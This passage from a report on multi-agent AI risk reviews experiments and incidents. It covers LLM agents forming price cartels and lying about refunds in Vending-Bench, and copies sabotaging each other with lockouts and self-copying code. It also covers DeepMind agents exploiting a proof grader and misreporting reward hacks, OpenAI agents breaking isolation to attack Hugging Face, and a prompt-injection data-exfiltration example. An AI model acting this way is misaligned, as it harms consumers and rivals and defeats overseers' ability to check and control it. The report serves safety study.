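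Groups haven't shown much advantage in tests of this kind. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens to think through questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%. Tran and Kiela argue that passing messages can only lose information, but expect teams to catch up when the material is so long or confusing that a single agent uses it badly.

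Groups do work faster. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic's team of ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points higher than the best single agent. The team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a limit of ten million tokens. However, Anthropic reports that this speed comes at a higher cost, so the result doesn't show that ten agents do better on the same budget.

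*RoboTeam* (2026), a test in which agents control groups of robot arms, shows that a team's advantage over a single agent can depend on the time limit. A single agent and three kinds of team all eventually completed 27 to 29 tasks, but with a shorter time limit the teams completed 22 or 23 and the single agent 14. On the tasks with the most robot arms, the typical time was 22 hours for the single agent and 5.5 hours for a team with a hierarchy. A similar difference in the speed of an attack would matter for safety even if a single agent could eventually carry out the same attack, because defenders would have much less time to notice the team's.

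Testers also have to decide which tools the single agent gets. If it has all of the group's tools and the group still does better on the same budget, the gain comes from working together. If it has only its own tools, the group may do better simply because its members have more access between them. Safety testers should care about both kinds of gain, since the owners in the hotel example never approved the combined access.

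If groups add nothing beyond their tools and computing power, developers could look for many of a group's dangerous abilities by testing one agent with all the group's tools and plenty of computing power. This would be much simpler than assembling every possible group, although testers would still have to guess which tools to combine.

### Anthropic's swarm

One of the most relevant experiments is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The company told 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search assigned parts of the code independently. The figures here are for Claude Mythos Preview:

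| | Tokens used | Flaws found | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 6.5 million | 21 | about 310,000 |
| Swarm, all code | 27 million | 266 | about 100,000 |
| Swarm, core code only | 27 million | roughly 133 | about 200,000 |

Anthropic considers the swarm and the independent agents comparable in tokens used per flaw in the core code, where the independent agents were told to look. Across all findings, the swarm looks three times as efficient, but about half of its findings were outside the core code. The 200,000 in the last row is only a rough guide, because it includes tokens the swarm used to search elsewhere.

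The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using about four times as many tokens. Anyone relying on just one of the methods would therefore miss many flaws. Some of the difference must come from where the agents looked, since the swarm could search wherever it expected to find flaws most easily. A test would have to give independent agents the same 27 million tokens and the same freedom to show whether the swarm found flaws they couldn't find, or only ones they hadn't looked for.

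The swarm's behaviour is more worrying than its score. Its agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although they all started with identical instructions. Anthropic had asked them to find flaws, so it had more or less approved the overall ability, but the agents worked out for themselves how to divide the work. Anthropic expects such coordination to eventually beat uncoordinated searching.

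Anderson thinks coordination would help more in real attacks than it did here. Agents working independently can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attacker may need to chain several flaws together before anyone responds. Agents can also tell each other what kind of flaw to look for, as OpenAI agents did when they shared exploits on a message board while attacking the AI company Hugging Face.

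Agents are worse at tasks where they depend on one another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game, and the games were bad. Agents running on older models proposed hundreds of code changes that often conflicted and went unused. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

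Identical agents may also discover less than you would expect from their number. When Anthropic told a swarm to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that simulates light. An open economy with many different models would probably try more combinations, both good and bad.

Another of Anthropic's tests measured how well agents combine private knowledge. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

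These results suggest that poor coordination now limits what many groups of agents can do, and that better models are removing this limit. A single agent with all the facts still does best, but such an agent may not exist in an open economy, because owners often keep their data to themselves.

### Would specialists with limited abilities be safer?

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that groups of agents could make AI safer. They want developers to build systems from specialist agents and limit what each one can know, do and spend. Removing a general model's ability to manipulate people, for example, may also make it worse at useful work, while an agent that specializes in reading invoices may never need that ability.

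Specialists should also be easier to check. A tester can compare an agent with a short list of what it may read, which tools it may use and what it should produce. If something goes wrong, investigators can look for the agent responsible and fix it without shutting down the rest. People can also read the messages between agents, whereas they often struggle to interpret what happens inside a large model. Although Tomašev and colleagues worry about patchwork AGI, they suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate how its members interact.

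Hyland and colleagues give the example of a company's assistant that can read private data, reads text from untrusted websites, and can send messages outside the company. A prompt injection on a website could trick the assistant into sending out the data. They propose to avoid giving one agent all three kinds of access.

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may need more computing power for the same general ability, and that some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to divide. Some abilities are both useful and dangerous, so developers can't just leave them out. For these, Hyland and colleagues recommend dividing the steps that could lead to harm between agents, for example by having one agent propose an action and another approve it.

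All of this assumes that somebody controls the connections between agents. Dividing the three kinds of access among three agents helps only if they can't freely pass information and requests to one another. If they can, the group regains the dangerous combination, as in Spera's rule. A company can prevent this among its own agents. But in an open economy, each owner controls only one specialist, and a stranger's assistant may be able to hire all three.

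The orchestrator is a particular weakness. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with unlimited information and authority could become a new general system with all the old risks. They suggest using several orchestrators with narrow roles that check one another. A company can insist on this for its own agents, but it can't stop somebody else from writing an unrestricted orchestrator and connecting it to the same specialists.

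Limits can also stop working as agents learn. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery company where planners supply routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles and repair agents fix broken communication links. At first, a supervisor can stop deliveries to a region by withholding its routes. Later, the checkers learn to keep old routes and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. The next time the supervisor withholds the routes, a checker sends an old one to a dispatcher over a repaired link, and deliveries continue even though every agent has stayed within its permissions.

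The supervisor could regain control by requiring current permission for every dispatch, no matter how the dispatcher got the route. Han and Boyle point out that this works only if every dispatch goes through the same check. When the agents belong to several organisations, there may be no one who controls every way of sending out a vehicle.

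## Do competing agents form cartels or sabotage one another?

Agents can do harm together using only the abilities they were approved to have. For example, two hotels' agents that are allowed to set room prices can overcharge travellers by never undercutting each other. Agents whose tasks conflict can also sabotage each other's work. Both have happened repeatedly in tests, although the results depend heavily on the model, its instructions and the information available to it.

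### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two neighbouring hotels each set a high or a low price every day, with these invented daily profits:

| | Neighbour's price is high | Neighbour's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | $1,000 | $300 |
| Own price is low | $1,400 | $600 |

On any one day, a hotel earns more by charging the low price, whatever its neighbour charges. If the hotels competed only once, each would charge it and earn $600. But they compete every day. Suppose each agent charges the high price until the other cuts its price, and then charges the low price permanently. An agent that cuts its price now gains $400 that day and loses $400 on every later day.

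Whether a cut is worthwhile depends on the agent's patience. Economists measure patience by a number δ between 0 and 1, the value today of a dollar of profit tomorrow. If δ is 0.9, a dollar tomorrow counts as 90 cents and a dollar the day after as 81 cents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the condition for high prices to last:

δ ≥ (profit from cutting − profit when both are high) ÷ (profit from cutting − profit when both are low)

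For the hotels, this is (1,400 − 1,000) ÷ (1,400 − 600) = 0.5, so high prices can last if each agent values tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's. Economists call this tacit collusion because neither side has to propose anything. It is hard to prosecute because competition law mainly targets agreements.

Almost any business is patient enough. Even at an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today. Noticing the cuts may be harder. If each hotel has only a one-in-four chance of noticing a cut by the other, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The sellers also have to reach the high price to begin with. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory shows which prices can last but doesn't predict which ones sellers will charge.

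### From simple learning programs to language models

Much of the concern about AI sellers comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano and three co-authors let simple programs learn to set prices by Q-learning. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from every possible price, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. After each round, it updated one estimate using the profit it had just made and the highest profit it estimated it could make from the next round onward. It occasionally tried a random price.

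The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to cooperate. They also learned to punish a price cut for several rounds, gradually easing the punishment. Sceptics doubted that real businesses would use such programs, which need long and costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't send messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating.

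Each product cost $1 to supply. Two sellers competing normally would charge $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually wins sales, the average price was $1.69, or 49% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Without the reminder, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

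The problem persists in newer models. Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, without the reminder, and the average price was $1.79, which is 71% of the way to the monopoly price. A few runs with high prices raised the average, and the median was 56% of the way.

The prospect of retaliation seems to explain only part of the high prices. Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and let it choose again. The agents' prices rose by about 4 cents on average, a small change compared with the 45 cents between the competitive and monopoly prices. The agents also retaliated only mildly. In the runs with the highest prices, when one seller cut its price by $1, the other typically cut by about 10 cents in the next round. The same estimates imply that the other would eventually cut by only 20 cents, even if the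 first seller never raised its price again. The models may tend to avoid price cuts whether or not a cut would be punished.

### Which results hold up?

Keppo and colleagues ran a similar market with a small DeepSeek model and gave each agent an exact level of patience, δ. Two agents with δ = 0.95 charged $1.80 on average, while two with δ = 0 charged the competitive price. But Fish and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits barely changed its prices. As in Liang and Xu's negotiations, a precise number may affect an agent's behavior more than a general description.

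Differences between the sellers lowered prices. A patient agent and an impatient one charged an average of $1.62, and when only one seller could see the other's past prices, the average was $1.58. Against a Q-learning program, which didn't respond to attempts to keep prices high, the language model also ended up close to the competitive price. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one had little effect on prices, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's prices.

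Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, but their results with GPT-5-mini are less reassuring. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. Pairs with unequal patience charged $2.00 and pairs with unequal data charged $2.09, both still above the monopoly price. Impatient agents charged about $1.05, far below the normal competitive price, so GPT-5-mini agents don't seem to be calculating the most profitable price. The patient pair charged only $1.04 when instructed to avoid collusion, but a business that profits from high prices has little reason to add that instruction.

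The number of sellers matters as well. Keppo and colleagues report that prices with five sellers were only 3% above the competitive level. However, they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and their demand formula implies that more sellers would compete the price down further. The table uses that formula to work out the right comparison for each market:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price the agents charged | Monopoly price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
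|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | $2.10 | 26% |

Extra sellers do seem to help once there are more than three, but with five, prices were still at least 15% or so above the competitive level. That figure is an underestimate because the five never settled on a common price, and it is based on the lowest price charged in the final round, which averaged $1.51 across the runs.

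Bichler and colleagues tested a harsher market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairings of ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price. This happened in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB and in five of the seven with it. The result casts doubt on how far Calvano's finding extends beyond Q-learning and markets where products differ. But learning was slow when neither program used its rival's prices, with a pair typically needing about 600,000 rounds, or more than a year at one price a minute.

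Language models either kept prices high or competed them down, depending on how the researchers set them up. Agents that chose a price every round after reading the full price history kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries, and chose a new mix of prices only every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another. A regulator who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss other settings that affect prices. In some mixed pairs, one agent kept its price near the maximum and the other charged slightly less, so both stayed above cost.

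Anthropic reports collusion in larger groups of three to eight agents playing a pricing game. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers of identical goods would also match prices under perfect competition. Anthropic doesn't say how far above cost the matched prices were, so it's hard to tell whether the agents without a channel were colluding or competing.

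Sellers can also avoid competing by sharing out the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several products to supply ended up dividing the products between them.

### Claude in Vending-Bench Arena

Most of these experiments let agents communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines and can email one another. Each tries to finish with the most money.

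In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and invented cheaper quotes to get discounts from a supplier. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that it later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Opus 4.6 and two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

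Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed the bad behaviour on two kinds of training, one in business skills and one in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model no longer lied or tried to gain power over competitors. It still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is too strong. In one run, Opus 4.8 joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that didn't keep to the agreed prices.

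Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted prices around twice as high. Anthropic also found it somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection. This is a problem for an open economy, where agents need to resist cheating without cheating others. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models may differ in other ways. Opus 4.8 did much better in a single-player version of the test when it spent less effort on reasoning.

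The improvement didn't last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered passing a pricing agreement off as "market stabilization". Despite its misconduct, Fable 5 finished last of the three models in the Arena.

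Claude Opus 5 behaved badly too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal but later moved towards it. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Yet Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. A good score on a general audit is evidently a poor guide to how a model will treat its competitors.

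Cartels among agents can also collapse quickly. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a contest in which every agent bought drinks for $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Undercutting by one cent reduces the seller's profit per bottle by less than 2% and can win most of the customers, who nearly always choose the cheapest drinks. But customers gain little from the cartel's collapse if the price stays at $2.14, which is still 43% above cost.

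The Arena shows what these models can do when money is the goal and nobody enforces the law. It is weak evidence of how often they would do it in a real business, because there are few runs and the models often realise they are in a simulation. Some reasoned that their actions couldn't hurt anyone. That reasoning wouldn't apply in a real shop, but a model could still use it if it mistook the shop for a simulation.

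### Agents that sabotage one another

Anthropic tested open conflict by giving three copies of the same Claude model a shared codebase. It told each copy to convert the code to a different programming language, so at most one could succeed, and didn't mention the other copies. The company ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours at a time.

Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Their attacks grew more aggressive and eventually included self-copying software. No agent started with a harmful goal; each was only trying to carry out its instructions. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of conflict between loyal agents whose principals want different things.

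The endings varied greatly by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. But more capable models didn't reliably avoid fighting. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

A truce may not serve the users either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and one of them looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. Stopping the fight was sensible, but the users should have chosen the language.

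Anthropic based the experiment on a conflict it had seen in real use, but the agents in the experiment had unusual power over a system they all shared. A traveller's assistant normally can't shut down a hotel's agent, so the closest real parallel is probably a company whose departments send agents into the same software.

Strangers' agents can also damage a shared service without intending harm, just by overusing it. In another Anthropic test, agents competing for limited capacity sent automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million of them and accepted 117.

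### Would an open economy be more competitive?

Most of these pricing experiments had two to five sellers, and nobody could enter the market. In an open economy, high prices would attract new sellers. To see how this affects collusion, suppose that n identical sellers share the customers equally, a seller that cuts its price slightly gets them all, and the punishment leaves everyone with no profit. High prices then last only if

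δ ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ n

Two sellers can sustain a cartel if each values tomorrow's profit at least 50% as much as today's. The threshold rises to 90% for ten sellers and 99% for 100. Since businesses value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, even 100 sellers could collude in theory. In practice, one seller that refuses to join could ruin the cartel. If each of ten sellers has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others, all ten join only 35% of the time.

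Competing agents won't be independent if they all run on the same model. Ten copies of a model that always agrees to join a cartel could collude as easily as two, but one copy of GPT-5.5 among them might be enough to prevent the cartel. Copies can also stop cooperating together. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

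How much entry helps will depend on the product. Someone can launch another translation agent in an afternoon, but a new hotel takes years to build. Evidence from real markets suggests that local competitors matter. Keppo and colleagues cite a finding by Assad and colleagues that German petrol stations' margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. One station that sets prices without an algorithm may therefore protect customers, at least until it adopts one too.

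Buyers' agents could make price cuts more profitable by comparing every offer. If travellers in the hotel example hardly shop around, a hotel that cuts its price earns $1,100 instead of $1,400, and the patience needed to keep prices high falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The assistants in the Magentic Marketplace mostly contacted only a few businesses and took the first offer, so agents like these would do little to break up a cartel.

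Private bargaining may do more to weaken cartels. If a hotel's agent gives discounts in confidential conversations, a neighbouring hotel can't easily see them and retaliate. If public listings show every price at once, the neighbour can respond within seconds. Public prices help honest buyers compare offers, but they also help sellers police a cartel.

Buyers' agents might also collude against sellers. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Normal competition would push the bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below that value, and their profit averaged 11.5% of it. When the instructions stressed that higher bids win more auctions, the profit almost vanished.

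## How does rule-breaking spread through a group of agents?

An agent that wouldn't break a rule on its own may do so after seeing others profit from breaking it. An agent that copies a cheat often knows that it is cheating, unlike one that unknowingly passes on a wrong train time. Cheating can also spread without the agreement that cartels like those in Vending-Bench Arena need, because one agent can copy another's trick without contacting it.

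### Cheating on 71 maths problems

One of the clearest cases comes from a Google DeepMind experiment in which six researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate. Some of the agents cheated instead, as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* reports. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* both describe the experiment.

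The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple ones to unsolved problems. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and an automatic grader accepted or rejected them. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, where every accepted proof was automatically added so that others could learn from it. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected".

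The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proved. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used this flaw to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

Much of the cheating spread through the library. Agents that opened it to look for good techniques found fake proofs, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Later, agents also passed it on in messages. The group's average time per problem fell from 92 seconds to 48, although the remaining problems were presumably harder. Tomašev and colleagues list a sudden improvement in problem-solving as a possible sign of patchwork AGI, but here the improvement came from cheating.

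The agents fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

Although 14% of the agents cheated, more might have done so if they had known about the flaw. Only 38 agents knew about it, and 14 of them (37%) used it. Nobody knows what the other 62 would have done, so the share willing to cheat could be anywhere from 14% to 76%.

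Like Doug and Mira in *Agents of Chaos*, these agents behaved differently from one another although they ran on the same model. Each had its own mathematical persona, which may explain some of the differences. They also came across the flaw at different times and in different ways, which is probably another reason.

### Why some agents gave in

The five converts started out following the rule. Some changed their minds when they saw fake proofs enter the library without any penalty. One concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". It was right, because only the faulty grader enforced the warning.

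The scoring also put honest agents at a disadvantage. The first agent to submit an accepted proof got the credit, and the problem then disappeared for everyone else. Some agents worked on real proofs, repeatedly lost the problems to agents that cheated, and gave up.

Some invented figures show how this pressure builds. Suppose an honest proof takes 30 minutes, and each minute there is a 5% chance that a cheat takes the problem. The chance that the problem is still available at the end is

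0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

If more agents start to cheat and the risk per minute rises to 10%, the chance falls to 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. Each agent that starts cheating therefore gives the remaining honest agents more reason to cheat too. Restaurants that lose customers to a competitor with fake reviews would face similar pressure, though they would keep the customers who know their food.

Small differences between agents can determine whether cheating spreads. In a hypothetical group of ten, one agent cheats unprompted, a second cheats once it has seen one agent get away with it, a third once it has seen two, and so on up to nine, so all ten end up cheating. But if the second agent needs to see two cheats instead of one, nobody follows the first. The two groups are almost identical, so a tester who knew only how honest the agents were on average couldn't tell in which group cheating would spread.

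*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, starts spontaneously in teams of agents and is "highly contagious", so DeepMind's case is unlikely to be a one-off. The paper proposes that agents treat an accepted cheat as a sign of what their group tolerates. If so, cheating should be most common among agents that see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and DeepMind's library marked every fake proof that way.

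Agents may also spread a cheat without admitting that it is one. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models submitted code containing a reward hack, but their written reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate. They could recognise such tricks as hacks but made excuses for them when evaluating their own actions. An agent that trusted another agent's explanation could easily copy the hack with the rest of the code.

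### Why the objectors couldn't stop it

Almost a quarter of DeepMind's agents protested, although nobody had asked them to police the others. Prover-beta checked the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, and filed reports demanding disqualifications. It also stopped proving anything until somebody restored fair rules. Prover-rho tested the flaw, chose not to use it, posted a public warning and left. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

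None of this worked. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback channel they thought reached the organisers, but nobody was watching it during the run. The agents couldn't dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader but couldn't make them. Even an organiser who was watching would have had only 27 minutes to respond.

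Public warnings also risk spreading cheating. Prover-rho's post named the trick, so it could have taught other agents to cheat as well as alerting them. It isn't clear whether any agent learned the trick this way.

According to The Next Web, the researchers argue that fixing the grader wouldn't be enough, because agents would keep finding new flaws. They add that the channels that spread the cheat also let other agents discover it. On this view, cutting off communication would have removed the objectors without preventing the cheating. This argument is only partly convincing. Prover-theta found the flaw by itself and might have taken many of the problems alone, but other agents learned the trick from the library. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run the same group with the library closed.

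The behaviour recurred in other runs, but the timings and percentages come from a single run. They also depend on choices the researchers made, such as giving all the credit to the fastest agent and leaving complaints unread. Prover-phi suspected that the problems were a test for cheating. If other agents did too, some may have protested because they thought they were being tested, and agents doing ordinary work might protest less.

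### Teams in which nobody takes charge

Unlike DeepMind's objectors, who knew what was wrong but had no power to fix it, agents in other groups have the power but don't use it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when a bystander doesn't help in an emergency because other people are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diffusion of responsibility makes teams of agents less safe than a single agent running on the same model.

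In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

It couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even if all 27 really had sepsis, the average cost would be

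(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

Because the budget allowed only 14 treatments, a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

The single agent wrote the whole program. The team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but five points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

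More capable models did not make worse teams in every task. In another task, agents had to build a program that recommended 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. The safety goal was to include very little misinformation, and the business goal was to attract many views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model that works safely in one team may therefore do badly in another.

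(The news task had an odd flaw. The safety goal allowed about two misinformation articles among the 50, but only 45 of the 90 articles were genuine, so any list had to include at least five. Since this affected single agents and teams alike, it doesn't explain the gap.)

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the agents' records for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Programmers tended to stick to their own modules, and those that noticed a problem sometimes ignored it or left it to someone else. This is partly a side effect of good behaviour, because developers train agents not to exceed their instructions.

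The table gives the average gain in safety on the sepsis task compared with the basic team, before and after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. All figures are in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
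| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, though not proof, because agents may also have been more careful in other ways in the runs where the program was tested. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

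A safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what a safe program had to do. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made agents more cautious in their own modules, which would explain why it worked well together with a lead. Using both the lead and the document brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level of safety with every model. In the news task, using both also closed most of the gap, except with Opus 4.6, where 8 points remained.

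Several more obvious remedies didn't reliably work. Having agents review one another's work wasn't reliable, even in versions where they were told to look for safety problems in the whole program. The group chat helped with some models, but its average gain in the table could be due to chance. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, but giving the job to one of them often did. This is consistent with each agent taking less responsibility when all of them share it.

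In these tasks, more safety always meant higher costs or fewer views, so the lead mainly moved the team's choice closer to the one a single agent would make. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and only on tasks where all the agents worked for the same owner. The results may not carry over to agents with different owners, since an airline, for example, is unlikely to let a hotel's lead agent edit its booking system.

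The researchers saw a similar pattern when teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some in response to unethical requests, such as for help evading sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single Opus 4.1 agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between a single agent and a team without an ethics lead was smaller.

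### Agents that were meant to work alone

Srinivasan and colleagues controlled which agents could talk to each other, so they could compare teams with single agents. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated without permission.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test and intended each one to work independently. About 1,200 of them came into contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained data from its systems. METR (2026), a non-profit that helped investigate, describes the 1,200 as "meant to be isolated from one another".

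OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and took responsibility publicly on 21 July. In late August it published a technical report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. OpenAI had asked for the outside investigation but limited it to the week of 7 to 13 July.

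OpenAI's agents had also spent roughly two months exchanging messages on a largely dormant German programming wiki, including tips on cheating at their tasks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, while researchers whom Clark quotes counted 18,000 posts. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests the company had found out.

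OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from the company but wouldn't say when. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. No US law required OpenAI to disclose either incident.

Both incidents complicate any comparison between connected and isolated agents. Suppose truly isolated agents cheat on 2% of tasks and connected ones on 14%, so that connection adds 12 percentage points. If a quarter of the "isolated" agents have secretly made contact and behave like connected ones, a tester will measure

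0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 14% = 5%

for the isolated group, and connection will seem to add only 9 points. The same mistake could also hide some of the benefits of connection. Anthropic's comparison of a swarm with independent agents, for example, is meaningful only if the independent agents really had no contact. There is no particular reason to doubt that they didn't, but testers now have to check this and can't simply assume it.

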